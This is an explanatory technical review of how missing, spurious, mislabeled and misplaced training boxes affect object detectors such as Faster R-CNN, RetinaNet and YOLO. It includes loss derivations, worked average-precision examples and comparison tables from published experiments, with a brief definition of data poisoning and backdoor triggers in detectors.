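# How object detectors degrade under missing, spurious and mislabeled training boxes

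## How boxes train a detector and how the damage is scored

An object detector finds objects in an image and gives each one a rectangle marking its location, a class name such as "bus" or "person", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Driver-assistance systems, security cameras and programs that read chest X-rays depend on this output.

Detectors learn from images that people have annotated by hand. An annotator draws a rectangle, called a bounding box or simply a box, around every object of interest and picks its class from a fixed set. COCO, the benchmark used in much of the research, has 80 classes and more than 100,000 training images. Annotators get tired, disagree about what counts as an object and skip small things in the background. Software that draws boxes automatically also makes mistakes. How much these mistakes hurt a detector depends on how training converts boxes into examples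 and how researchers score the detector.

### From one box to many examples

A detector evaluates a large set of candidate regions spread across the image. During training, each candidate needs a target, such as "bus", "person" or "no object", and the rule that supplies these targets is called label assignment. Most versions of the rule are based on intersection over union (IoU), the area two rectangles share divided by the total area they cover, which is 1 when they match exactly. Two squares 100 pixels wide, one shifted 10 pixels sideways from the other, share 9,000 pixels and cover 11,000, so their IoU is 0.82.

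*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) used a rule that later detectors adapted. It places nine reference rectangles, or anchors, in three sizes and three shapes, at each of about 2,400 positions, for a total of more than 20,000 candidates per image. An anchor becomes a positive example when its IoU with a training box exceeds 0.7, so a single box can create many positives. The best-fitting anchor for each box is also a positive, whatever its IoU. Any other anchor becomes an example of background if its IoU is below 0.3 for every box, and the remaining anchors are not used in training.

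Annotators do not mark the background, so any region without a box counts as background. An annotator who overlooks a pedestrian has in effect labeled that pedestrian as background.

Faster R-CNN is a two-stage detector. The first stage separates objects from background and proposes regions, and the second classifies each object and refines its box. One-stage detectors skip the proposals and predict classes and boxes for all candidates at once. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, estimate that a one-stage detector evaluates around 100,000 candidates per image, nearly all of them background, while only one or two thousand proposals reach the second stage of a two-stage detector. Two-stage detectors also train on only a sample of their candidates. Ren and colleagues drew 256 anchors per image for the first stage, at most half of them positive, and a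 typical second stage uses three negatives for each positive. RetinaNet, the one-stage detector that Lin and colleagues built, trains on almost all of its candidates. Those with an IoU of 0.5 or more with a labeled box are positives, those below 0.4 are background, and those in between are ignored.

The choice of assignment rule affects accuracy even when the boxes are perfect. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging the Gap Between Anchor-based and Anchor-free Detection*, compared RetinaNet with FCOS, a detector that treats every point inside a box as a possible positive and then filters by object size. Once they had equalised everything else, the assignment rule explained the whole remaining difference in accuracy. Their own rule, ATSS, collects the nine anchors nearest the centre of a box at each of five resolutions. From these 45, it keeps those whose centre lies inside the box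 and whose IoU with the box is at least one standard deviation above the mean. This gives about nine positives per object, whatever its size, whereas the two older rules give large objects far more. All other anchors become background.

Newer designs set the number of positives per box in advance. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-stage detector with 8,400 candidates and two output branches, one trained on up to ten positives per box and the other on exactly one. It also corrects an old fault in which an object too small to have any candidate's centre inside its box got no positives, so a correct box had the same effect as a missing one. Detectors of the DETR family pair each box with a single prediction and train all the unpaired predictions as background, as *MDS-DETR* (2026) explains. *OV-DEIM* (2026) describes the extra positives of the YOLO approach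 as potentially redundant. These extra positives amplify label errors less than their number suggests, because an invented box may produce ten false positives in training instead of one, but every genuine box also produces ten true ones.

### What the two losses do with a wrong label

Training adjusts the network to reduce two penalties, or losses. The classification loss compares the predicted class with the target for both positives and background. The box-regression loss compares the predicted rectangle with the drawn one. Ren and colleagues multiply the second loss by 1 for a positive and 0 for background, so the detector learns where to place box edges only from positives. A missing box therefore makes some classification targets wrong, but only reduces the number of examples for box regression.

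The usual classification loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the detector gave to the label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and 4.6 when it is 0.01, so a confident prediction that contradicts its label strongly affects the network's weight updates.

Suppose the training set contains a thousand regions that the network cannot tell apart, all of them rear views of silver hatchbacks. A share q of them carries the label "car" and the rest count as background. If the network gives all of them the same probability p of being a car, the average loss is

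−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).

The loss is lowest at p = q, where the slope of this expression is zero. With 800 of the thousand labelled, the best answer is 0.8. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) states more generally that minimising cross-entropy pushes predicted probabilities towards the frequencies of the labels. By this label-frequency principle, a detector trained on enough data gives an appearance a score that is roughly the share of training regions with that appearance that carry the label. An annotation error matters to the extent that it changes this share.

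The principle shows why the number of errors alone is a poor guide to the damage. Deleting one car box in five at random moves the score for every kind of car towards 0.8. If taxis make up a fifth of the cars and all of their boxes are deleted instead, the number of missing boxes is the same, but the score for taxis moves towards zero and the scores for other cars don't change.

The match between a detector's scores and its label frequencies is only approximate. A large network that sees the same images many times can memorise individual wrong labels instead of averaging over them. If a detector trains on a sample of candidates, its scores reflect the label frequencies in that sample, where background is far scarcer than in the image. Focal loss, which Lin and colleagues introduced with RetinaNet, also changes the scores. It multiplies cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ, where p is now the probability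 on the given label, so that the many easy background regions don't dominate training. At their preferred γ = 2, the loss on an example with p = 0.9 is divided by 100. Minimising focal loss without class weights gives the silver hatchbacks a score of about 0.63 instead of 0.8. More frequent labels still produce higher scores, but the scores are closer to 0.5. Lin and colleagues describe focal loss as the opposite of a robust loss because it concentrates training on hard examples. Mislabelled regions are inherently hard, so focal loss gives them more weight relative to easy examples.

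### Average precision, with a worked case

Researchers score a detector by running it on test images with trustworthy boxes and sorting its detections into true and false positives. *End-to-end training of object class detectors for mean average precision* (2016) describes the standard procedure, which matches each detection to the real object of its class that it overlaps most, provided the IoU passes a threshold, usually 0.5. The highest-scoring detection matched to each object is a true positive. All other detections are false positives, including extra detections of an object already found. Precision is the share of detections that are true positives, and recall is the share of real objects the detector finds.

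Take a test set with four cars, on which a detector returns five "car" rectangles. Going down the list in order of confidence:

| Rank | Confidence | Best IoU with a car | Result at IoU 0.5 | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.91 | true positive | 1/1 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.78 | true positive | 2/2 | 2/4 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.05 (a rubbish skip) | false positive | 2/3 | 2/4 |
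| 4 | 0.60 | 0.62 | true positive | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.66 (first car again) | false positive | 3/5 | 3/4 |

Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Before measuring it, one replaces each precision with the highest precision at the same or higher recall to remove dips in the curve. Here the first half of the recall axis has precision 1, the third quarter has precision 0.75, and the last quarter has precision 0 because the detector never found the fourth car. The area is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes.

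According to *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018), the 2007 edition of PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark, samples the curve at 11 recall values, while COCO samples it at 101. Either choice would change the example's AP by less than 0.01. The IoU threshold has a much larger effect. AP50 uses 0.5, as above. AP75 requires 0.75, so the fourth rectangle becomes a false positive and AP falls to 0.50. COCO AP averages over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and for the five rectangles it is 0.43. *Comparative analysis of deep learning image detection algorithms* lists this average as COCO's main metric and AP75 as its strict one. COCO also reports AP separately for small objects, those under 32 × 32 pixels. Confusingly, many papers call the COCO average "mAP" as well.

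Papers usually multiply the score by 100 and report it in points. The RetinaNet variants that Zhang and colleagues tested on COCO reached 37 to 39 AP. The five sizes of YOLO26 score between 40.9 and 57.5, and the largest model in *GTR* (2026) reaches 59.4. A loss of two or three points can therefore cancel the gain from a good deal of engineering work.

AP depends on the order of the confidence scores, not their values. Halving all five scores in the table leaves the AP at 0.69. This is one way mAP can fail to reflect damage from bad labels.

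### Four ways to get a box wrong

A training photograph might show a bus, a parked car, a pedestrian at the kerb and a postbox. Postboxes are not among the classes, so a correct annotation has three boxes.

If the annotator misses a pedestrian, the candidates on the pedestrian are trained as background. A spurious box, such as a "person" box around a postbox, creates positives where there is no person and contributes to both the classification and box-regression losses. A class flip gives a well-drawn box the wrong label, such as "truck" for a bus. The coordinates are still correct, and the first stage of a two-stage detector is unaffected because it only predicts whether an object is present. Flips are symmetric if the wrong class is random and paired if it is always the same one, as when every flipped bus becomes a truck. Coordinate jitter keeps the class but moves the edges of the box,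 so that a box on a parked car might cut off the bonnet. The box-regression loss then has a wrong target, and a few candidates near the IoU thresholds switch between positive and background.

Ryoo, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Noise Annotation*, cover the same four errors under the names missing annotation, bogus bounding box, categorization noise and localization noise. They give real examples from public datasets, such as a MacBook logo labeled "apple" and a truck icon on a traffic sign labeled as a truck. Experimenters have to simulate these errors randomly, and their methods differ. Ryoo and colleagues make a spurious box by putting a random class at a random position. Chan, Gujarati and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Effect of Common Annotation Faults on Object Detection Techniques*, copy an existing box to another place in the image. Neither method produces many boxes around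 things that look like the labeled class, as the logo and the icon do.

### What "20% noise" can mean

The noise rate is the share of the data with errors, but studies differ in what they count. The simplest definition counts boxes, so at a 20% noise rate the experimenter corrupts one in five boxes, picked at random from the whole training set.

The number of corrupted boxes depends heavily on whether a noise percentage counts images or boxes. Chan, Gujarati and colleagues first put one error into each of 10% of the images in a traffic dataset with 11,544 training images and 83,609 boxes. This corrupted 1,154 boxes, or 1.4% of them, and accuracy did not change significantly. They then switched to percentages of boxes, so "10% noise" could describe either experiment.

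Some studies of jitter move every box, so the percentage describes how far the edges move rather than how many boxes are wrong. A noise rate can also refer to a single class. If 1,000 of 100,000 boxes mark bicycles, relabelling all the bicycles is 1% noise across the dataset but 100% for the class. By the label-frequency principle, the 100% figure is the one that predicts the effect on bicycle detection.

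The combined setting of Ryoo and colleagues at 20% applies each of the four errors at 20%. If the errors fell independently, only about half of the original boxes (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%) would escape deletion, relabelling and displacement, and the training data would also contain invented boxes. A loss at "20%" in that setting is therefore not comparable with a loss at 20% missing boxes.

These rates include only the errors that the experimenter added. Chan, Gujarati and colleagues cite an analysis that found faults in 37% of COCO's own annotations, so the "0%" column in a results table refers to a dataset that already contains errors.

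### Deliberate errors

Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data to make the resulting detector fail in a particular way or become less accurate in general. A backdoor is a failure planted by poisoning that appears only when a chosen cue, the trigger, is in view. For example, a small printed pattern beside a pedestrian could make the detector miss the pedestrian. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker changes. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) counts it in images, so it must be converted into boxes like any other rate.

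## The four errors measured side by side

Random errors provide a baseline for judging deliberate ones. An attack that uses a hundred bad boxes is efficient only if it does more damage than a hundred random errors would. To measure the damage from random errors, researchers take a dataset with good boxes, introduce one kind of error at a known rate, train a detector on the result and score it on untouched test images. The main experiments that compare all four errors date from 2019 to 2024. *Confident Learning for Object Detection under Model Constraints* (2026) injects the same four errors into farming datasets, but measures how well a cleaning method recognises them rather than how much they reduce accuracy.

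### One error at a time on COCO

In 2023, Ryoo and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison. They trained Faster R-CNN on COCO for 12 passes through the data, introducing one kind of error at a time into 5% to 20% of the boxes. Without added errors, the detector reached a COCO AP of 37.4.

| Error | AP at 5% | AP at 10% | AP at 15% | AP at 20% | Loss at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class flips (symmetric) | 36.5 | 36.0 | 35.7 | 35.0 | 2.4 |
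| Coordinate jitter | 37.0 | 36.6 | 35.7 | 35.4 | 2.0 |
| Missing boxes | 37.1 | 36.8 | 36.4 | 36.1 | 1.3 |
| Spurious boxes | 37.1 | 36.9 | 36.6 | 36.5 | 0.9 |

These losses are small. When a fifth of the boxes have the wrong class label, the detector keeps 94% of its AP. In this range, the loss grows roughly in proportion to the error rate. AP falls by about 0.12 points for each percentage point of mislabeled boxes and by about 0.045 points for each percentage point of spurious boxes.

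Neighbouring rows are hard to rank. Flips and jitter tie at 15%, missing and spurious boxes tie at 5%, and Ryoo and colleagues report one score per setting with no margin of error. The gap between flips and spurious boxes is more reliable, since it is in the same direction at all four rates and reaches 1.5 points at 20%.

To see which mistakes detectors make after training on faulty labels, Ryoo and colleagues used TIDE, a toolbox that corrects only one type of mistake in a detector's output and then recalculates AP50. The larger the gain, the more that mistake had lowered the score. All the detectors in this table were trained with label errors at 20%, and the "mixture" column combines all four errors.

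| | Clean | Flips | Jitter | Missing | Spurious | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP50 | 58.1 | 55.7 | 55.8 | 57.0 | 57.2 | 43.3 |
| Gain from correcting wrong classes | 3.8 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Gain from correcting poorly placed rectangles | 7.0 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| Gain from removing detections of background | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 7.2 |
| Gain from adding missed objects | 8.0 | 8.7 | 8.5 | 8.3 | 7.9 | 9.7 |

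Class flips are the only training error that reappears as the same error in the detector's output, and they also increase the accuracy lost to missed objects. Jittered boxes barely affect how well the detector places its own boxes, and spurious boxes don't make it find more objects in empty background. At an annotation error rate of 20%, someone inspecting a detector's mistakes would therefore struggle to tell which kind of bad annotation it had learned from.

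### Higher rates, and how far to trust a single run

Chadwick and Newman (2019), in *Training Object Detectors With Noisy Data*, tested error rates up to 50% on KITTI, a dataset of street scenes photographed from a car. They trained SSD, a one-stage detector, from scratch on 5,985 images and reported AP for cars at KITTI's "moderate" difficulty level. With clean labels, the detector scored 0.629.

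| Error | What the rate counts | AP at 25% | AP at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class flips (paired, every box in the image) | images | 0.506 | 0.385 |
| Coordinate jitter | boxes | 0.577 | 0.502 |
| Spurious boxes (one extra box) | images | 0.560 | 0.587 |
| Missing boxes | boxes | 0.593 | 0.518 |
| Jitter, spurious and missing together | both | 0.457 | 0.317 |

Deleting half of all the boxes lowers AP by only 18%, a result that Chadwick and Newman single out as interesting. They also warn against comparing rows, because the rates count different things. In the spurious-box row, 50% means that one box was added to half of the images. KITTI has 39,597 boxes in 7,481 annotated images, or 5.3 per image, so this adds only about nine spurious boxes for every hundred real ones. The class flips are harsher than those on COCO, since they always substitute the same wrong class and mislabel every box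 in an affected image.

In the same row, doubling the number of spurious boxes raised AP from 0.560 to 0.587. Koksal, Ince and Alatan (2020), in *Effect of Annotation Errors on Drone Detection with YOLOv3*, reprint most of the table and remark that the loss from additional boxes is unrelated to the noise probability. Chance variation between training runs is a likelier explanation. Two runs on the same data end up with different scores because the starting weights and the order of the images differ, and here the choice of corrupted boxes differs too. The table has only one score per setting. If chance can move a score by 0.027, the gap of 0.016 between jitter and missing boxes at 25% is too small to interpret, while the losses from class flips, 0.123 and 0.244, are much larger than that. A network trained with a noise-resistant method on the combined errors scored 0.666, above the clean baseline,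 which also hints at instability, though Chadwick and Newman did not see this advantage in wider metrics.

Michielsen (2024), in *Every human makes mistakes*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested all four errors on Pascal VOC 2012 in steps of 10% of the boxes, up to 50%. Each step added errors to those from the previous step. Michielsen trained the one-stage detector YOLOv8 three times per setting and calculated 95% confidence intervals, but trained Faster R-CNN only once. The losses below are percentages of the COCO-style AP with clean training labels, about 0.54 for YOLOv8.

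| Error | YOLOv8 (three runs) | Faster R-CNN (one run) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing boxes | 4% at a rate of 30%, 4% at 40%, 15% at 50% | 12% at a rate of 10%, then close to YOLOv8 at 30% and 40% |
| Small spurious boxes | no trend | 18% at a rate of 10%, then erratic |
| Coordinate jitter | 10% at a rate of 40% | almost the same as YOLOv8 |
| Class flips | 12% at a rate of 50% | 48% at a rate of 50% |

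The YOLOv8 column is more reliable because it comes from three runs, while the Faster R-CNN column comes from one. Faster R-CNN loses 12% when a tenth of the boxes are missing, then recovers as more are removed, which is probably chance variation like that in the KITTI table. Three runs are still few, and the YOLOv8 intervals for missing boxes widen at rates of 20% to 40%. The steady decline under class flips is clearer, with narrow intervals at most rates.

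For small spurious boxes, YOLOv8's average AP stayed between 0.534 and 0.545 at every rate. Larger ones, which covered more than a quarter of the image on average, had a similar effect. YOLOv8 probably learned almost nothing from random rectangles with random labels. Michielsen suggests instead that the extra boxes act as regularisation, a disturbance that stops a network from memorising its training images, but regularisation should improve the score on test images, and no clear improvement appears. The spurious boxes did lower AP at the very strict IoU threshold of 0.95, which fell from 0.14 to 0.12 at the first step and then stayed near that level.

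YOLOv8 probably looks more robust in this experiment than it is, for two reasons. It started from weights trained on COCO, whose classes include all 20 of Pascal VOC's, so it could already detect those classes before training on the corrupted boxes. Training also used an uncorrupted validation set to check progress. The experiment therefore measures how much bad boxes degrade an existing detector, which is a common situation in practice but a milder test than training from scratch.

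The jitter, however, is larger than its description suggests. Michielsen describes shifting each box's centre by up to 10% and rescaling its sides by up to 10%, but the moved boxes have an average IoU of only 0.55 with the originals, and a quarter have an IoU of about 0.41 or less. This is probably because the published pseudocode applies the shift to coordinates that run from 0 to 1 across the whole image. A tenth of the image is a small shift for a box around a bus in the foreground, but it can move a box around a distant bottle completely off it. As the jitter rate rose to 50%, AP at the 0.95 IoU threshold fell from 0.14 to 0.025.

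### Whether mixed errors compound

Real datasets contain all four errors together, and Ryoo and colleagues found that the mixture is much worse than any one of them. The table below shows their scores and the state of the annotations. The last two columns are calculated, again assuming independent errors, with as many invented boxes as deleted ones. Ryoo and colleagues describe the exact sampling procedure only in a supplement.

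| Rate of each error | AP | Real objects with an untouched box | Boxes with the wrong class or no object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.4 | 100% | 0% |
| 5% | 35.7 | 86% | 10% |
| 10% | 33.1 | 73% | 19% |
| 20% | 26.6 | 51% | 36% |
| 30% | 16.2 | 34% | 51% |
| 40% | 1.0 | 22% | 64% |

At 5% each, the mixture lowers the score by 1.7 points, close to the 1.9-point sum of the separate losses. At 20% each, it lowers the score by 10.8 points, while the separate losses add up to 6.6. Ryoo and colleagues conclude that the errors act independently at low rates, and that at higher rates they "start to overlap and exhibit synergistic effects". They also point out that the mixture contains more noise, which is a different explanation for the result.

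A fairer test holds the total number of errors fixed. The mixture at 5% each has about 20 errors per hundred boxes and lowers the score by 1.7 points. Twenty errors of a single kind per hundred boxes lower it by between 0.9 and 2.4 points, with an average of 1.65. At this error rate, mixing the errors does no extra damage. The mixture at 20% each has about 80 errors per hundred boxes, but Ryoo and colleagues did not publish the single-error runs at 80% needed for the same comparison. Adding the losses from four single-error runs at 20% predicts the mixture's loss only if damage stays proportional to the number of errors up to 80%. Michielsen's results for missing boxes suggest that it doesn't, because YOLOv8 lost 4% of its AP with 40% of the boxes missing and 15% with half of them missing.

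Combined errors show little sign of compounding on other datasets. On KITTI, the separate losses from jitter, spurious boxes and missing boxes add up to 0.157 at 25% and 0.280 at 50%, while the losses from all three combined were 0.172 and 0.312. The excess is about as large as the unexplained rise in the spurious-box row.

*Robust Tiny Object Detection in Aerial Images amidst Label Noise* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) combined class flips with jitter on AI-TOD-v2.0, a set of 28,036 aerial images in which the average object is under 13 pixels across. At a noise level of 20%, flips alone lowered the AP50 of the one-stage detector FCOS by 2.3 points, and jitter alone lowered it by 4.7. Together they lowered it by 6.4, slightly less than the sum of 7.0. Both this mixture and the previous one show that combined errors don't always do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Neither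 mixture includes all four errors, though, so an interaction that needs all four is still possible.

The TIDE results on COCO offer some support for an interaction between the errors. Removing detections of background gains 7.2 points for the detector trained on the mixture, against 4.0 for the clean detector, although no single error at 20% raised this figure. The mixture seems to make the detector worse at telling objects from background. Eighty errors of one kind per hundred boxes might do the same, so these results don't show whether the combination of errors or their total number is responsible.

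The label-frequency principle does not explain the collapse to an AP of 1.0. With each error at 40%, a visible car has a 36% chance of a box labeled "car", a 40% chance of no box, and a 24% chance of a box labeled as some other class. The detector should still give cars a higher "car" score than it gives empty road, and AP depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector that had learned these frequencies would do far better than 1.0. The training of Faster R-CNN probably broke down at that error rate, and some other detectors in the same test kept more of their accuracy.

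### Counting some mistakes as worse than others

All the losses so far are measured in mAP, which counts every false detection equally. Chan, Gujarati and colleagues object that this hides dangerous mistakes. Mistaking a truck for a bus is a small error, but a driving system that mistakes a truck for a green traffic light may drive into the truck.

They built a tool that injects errors into any dataset stored in COCO's file format. It can delete boxes, duplicate them at random positions, change their class, or move them at random and shrink them by 30%. It can also change a box's class to one in a different superclass, a family of related classes such as vehicles. They applied each error to 10% and 30% of the boxes in three datasets (real traffic scenes, simulated traffic scenes and chest X-rays), except that they left the fifth error out of the X-ray dataset because it has no superclasses.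 They trained Faster R-CNN and two versions of the one-stage detector YOLOv3, and ran each experiment 20 times, far more than the other groups did.

Their score, Object Precision Delta, changes the precision that goes into average precision. With TP true positives and FP false positives so far, precision becomes

TP / (TP + w × FP),

where w is 0.5 for a false positive that names the wrong class within the right superclass, 2 for one in the wrong superclass, and 1 otherwise. Take two real cars and three "car" detections, of which the first and third are correct. Ordinary precision after the third detection is 2/3, and the AP is 0.83. If the wrong detection was really a truck, precision is 2/2.5 and the AP rises to 0.90. If it was a traffic light, precision is 2/4 and the AP falls to 0.75.

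On the real traffic scenes, flipping the class of 10% of the boxes lowered YOLOv3's mAP from 0.43 to 0.39, a loss of 9%. The superclass-aware score fell from 0.49 to 0.34, a loss of 31%. This score was higher than mAP with clean labels but lower with flipped ones. This is consistent with the detector mostly confusing classes within the same superclass when the labels were clean, but not after they were flipped.

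The size of that fall depends partly on how the score is defined. Chan, Gujarati and colleagues chose the weights 0.5 and 2 after trying several combinations, and other weights would give a different fall. The damaged detector's score also leaves out any object that the clean detector got wrong, so the 0.49 and the 0.34 may not cover the same objects. The fall also depends on how the flips were simulated. A random replacement label often lands outside the original family, whereas a tired annotator is more likely to write "truck" for "bus". Such flips might lower mAP just as much but lower the new score much less.

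Moved and shrunken boxes also look worse on the superclass-aware score than on mAP. With 10% of the boxes affected, the smaller YOLOv3 version's mAP went from 0.44 to 0.43, which is within the margin of error, but its superclass-aware score fell from 0.59 to 0.51. Chan, Gujarati and colleagues suggest that objects in one family tend to have boxes of similar size, and that wrong sizes in training therefore lead the detector to confuse families. Duplicated boxes did the least damage on both scores.

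### The order of harm

The next table compares four of the experiments by the percentage of the clean score that each error removes. The error rates differ, so reading across a row is more informative than comparing entries down a column.

| Experiment | Class flips | Jitter | Missing | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryoo and colleagues: COCO, 20% of boxes | 6% | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| Chadwick and Newman: KITTI, rate of 50% | 39% (rate in images) | 20% | 18% | 7% (rate in images) |
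| Michielsen: Pascal VOC, YOLOv8, 50% of boxes | 12% | 10% (at 40%) | 15% | no trend |
| Zhu and colleagues: AI-TOD-v2.0, FCOS | 13% (at 40%) | 47% of AP50 (40% jitter in every box) | under 13% (at 60%) | under 13% (at 60%) |

In most of the experiments, random spurious boxes do the least damage. This holds on COCO, in all three of Chan, Gujarati and colleagues' datasets, and for YOLOv8 on Pascal VOC. The KITTI figures are too erratic, and involve too few boxes, to support or contradict this. Faster R-CNN on Pascal VOC is an exception, but that result rests on one run per setting. The finding applies only to boxes that experimenters placed without regard to their contents.

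Class flips usually degrade detectors more than missing boxes do. This is true at every rate on COCO, and on the aerial images, flips at 40% do more harm than deletions at 60%. But for YOLOv8 on Pascal VOC, missing boxes do more harm once half of the boxes are gone.

The studies disagree mainly about jitter. It is the second most harmful error on COCO but by far the most harmful on the aerial images, where Zhu and colleagues report that a level of 30% removes nearly half of the mAP. *FMG-Det* (2025) cites earlier work in which box noise has a much greater impact than class noise. *Impact of annotation quality on model performance*, a study of welding defect detection, advises annotators to prioritize accurate location over the right category.

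Much of this conflict arises because a jitter percentage can mean two things. Zhu and colleagues shift or rescale every box by up to 30% of the object's size, while the 20% on COCO is the share of boxes that are jittered. Ryoo and colleagues also used milder jitter because they considered earlier simulations too strong. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026), which reviews how researchers generate such errors, calls most of the methods relatively simplistic and lists schemes as different as growing every box by up to 10 pixels and shifting it in proportion to its size. Object size matters too, since a three-pixel shift is trivial for a bus but serious for something 13 pixels wide.

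The scoring rule can also change how the errors rank. In *Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage for Trauma Patients* (2024), which looks for bleeding in head scans, missing boxes were the most harmful error, ahead of boxes that were too small, too large or off-centre by up to 10%. A detection counted as correct at an IoU of 0.1 or 0.3. At such low thresholds, a detector can learn imprecise box edges with little effect on its score, but every bleed it misses still counts fully against it.

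These rankings compare damage per error, and the most damaging error is also the rarest in practice. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had several people re-annotate four benchmarks and compared the results with the original boxes. In COCO's validation images, missing boxes equaled 7.3% of the original total, misplaced boxes 9.5% and wrong classes 0.3%, counting only objects at least 40 pixels tall on which the new annotators largely agreed. With smaller and less certain objects included, the figures were 44.1%, 21.0% and 0.7%.

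If COCO's training images have errors at the lower rates, and each error does as much harm as a simulated one on COCO, then wrong classes would lower AP by about 0.04 points, missing boxes by about 0.5 and misplaced boxes by nearly 1. These estimates are rough because real misplacements may be milder than simulated ones, and annotators skip small objects more often than random deletion removes them.

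Experts checked a sample of 600 COCO images for the same study and found that the original annotations had no box for 13.1% of the visible objects. If the training images are similar, deleting 20% of the existing boxes lowers the share of objects with a box from about 87% to about 70%. The measured loss of 1.3 points would then be the effect of that drop alone, since the baseline of 37.4 already includes any loss from the boxes that were originally missing.

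## Missing boxes

Deleting a fifth of COCO's boxes at random lowers Faster R-CNN's AP by only 1.3 points, even though each deletion both removes an example of the class and makes the detector train on a real object as if it were background. These false background examples mainly lower the detector's confidence and affect its AP much less.

### One unlabeled pedestrian

If an annotator misses a pedestrian, the first stage of Faster R-CNN treats the anchors on that pedestrian as background. Each time training processes the image, it samples about 250 of some 20,000 background anchors. Each anchor on the pedestrian has roughly a 1-in-80 chance of being sampled, so the mistake barely affects the first stage.

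Missing boxes affect the second stage more, because the first stage still recognizes the unlabeled pedestrian as an object and proposes it, and real objects make up a much larger share of the proposals than of the anchors. In *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection*, Wu, Bodla and colleagues (2018) attribute most of the damage to the second stage. When they deleted 30% of the boxes for the first stage only, the detector's accuracy did not change.

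A one-stage detector such as RetinaNet trains on every candidate box that covers an unlabeled pedestrian, every time it processes the image. Focal loss worsens the problem by increasing the pedestrian's loss relative to that of ordinary background. Suppose the network gives the pedestrian a "person" score of 0.9 and a patch of road a score of 0.1. With both treated as background, the pedestrian's cross-entropy loss is 22 times the road's. At the γ of 2 that Lin and colleagues prefer, focal loss multiplies the pedestrian's loss by 0.81 and the road's by 0.01, which raises the ratio to about 1,770.

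Online hard example mining, which trains only on the candidates with the highest losses, has a similar weakness. Once a detector can recognize pedestrians, an unlabeled pedestrian produces some of the highest background losses in the image. Wu and colleagues expect both techniques to backfire when boxes are missing, since their designers assumed complete labels.

### Lower scores in the same order

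Under the label-frequency principle, a detector's score s for a given appearance matches the share of regions with that appearance that carry the label. Deleting each box with probability p, regardless of what the object looks like, lowers both the labeled share and the score to (1 − p)s.

All scores for the class shrink by the same factor, so their order, and therefore AP, stays the same. The deletion rate can differ between classes without changing mAP, because each class has its own AP. However, a working detector usually reports only detections above a fixed confidence threshold t. After the deletions, it reports an object only if the object's original score was at least t/(1 − p).

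The five "car" detections from the earlier worked case show the effect, with four real cars in the test set and a threshold of 0.5:

| Detection | Complete labels | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First car | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Second car | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Rubbish skip | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Third car | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| First car again | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Recall at a threshold of 0.5 | 3/4 | 2/4 | 0/4 |
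| AP50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

At p = 0.3, a car needs an original score of 0.71 to pass the 0.5 threshold. At p = 0.6 it would need 1.25, which is impossible, so the detector reports no cars even though its AP is still 0.69. Multiplying the threshold by 1 − p, which gives 0.35 at p = 0.3 and 0.20 at p = 0.6, restores exactly the original detections. Focal loss moves the scores closer to 0.5 but never across it, so a detector trained with it would miss the same cars at the 0.5 threshold.

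The factor 1 − p applies when training uses all background regions. If training uses every positive but only a share r of the background, an unmistakable car gets a score of (1 − p)/((1 − p) + rp). In the first stage, r is about 1/80, so with p = 0.3 the score is 0.995. This is consistent with Wu and colleagues finding no effect when they deleted boxes for the first stage alone.

The derivation assumes unlimited training data. It also assumes that deletion ignores appearance, which is rarely true of real annotators.

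### How well the prediction holds

Wu and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on Pascal VOC with 30%, 40% and 50% of the boxes deleted. AP50 fell from 81.3 to 76.8, 74.6 and 69.1, respectively. The ideal case wrongly predicts no loss of AP, though the error is modest at 30%. Its prediction about confidence is more accurate, since the gap between the detectors trained with and without the deletions widened as Wu and colleagues raised the confidence threshold for keeping detections. They advise practitioners to tune the threshold separately for each class.

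They also checked whether the detector had memorized the unlabeled objects as background. Its mAP on its training images was 84. If it had memorized them, it would have missed about 30% of the objects in those images, and its mAP could hardly have exceeded 70.

In *Sampling Techniques for Large-Scale Object Detection from Sparsely Annotated Objects*, Niitani, Akiba and colleagues (2018) ran a similar test on COCO with another version of Faster R-CNN. For each class in each image, they deleted either all of the boxes or none, with deletion probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. COCO AP fell from 36.8 to 34.2, 31.7 and 27.3, respectively.

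Both groups then separated the two kinds of harm. They kept a list of the deleted boxes and trained another detector that ignored any proposal overlapping one of them. This detector still had fewer positives, but it no longer trained on real objects as background. The difference between its score and the ordinary detector's score measures the harm from the wrong background examples.

| Experiment | Boxes deleted | Total loss | From fewer positives | From wrong background |
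|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues: Pascal VOC, AP50 | 30% | 4.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| | 40% | 6.7 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| | 50% | 12.2 | 6.7 | 5.4 |
| Niitani and colleagues: COCO AP | 30% | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| | 50% | 5.1 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| | 70% | 9.4 | 7.8 | 1.7 |
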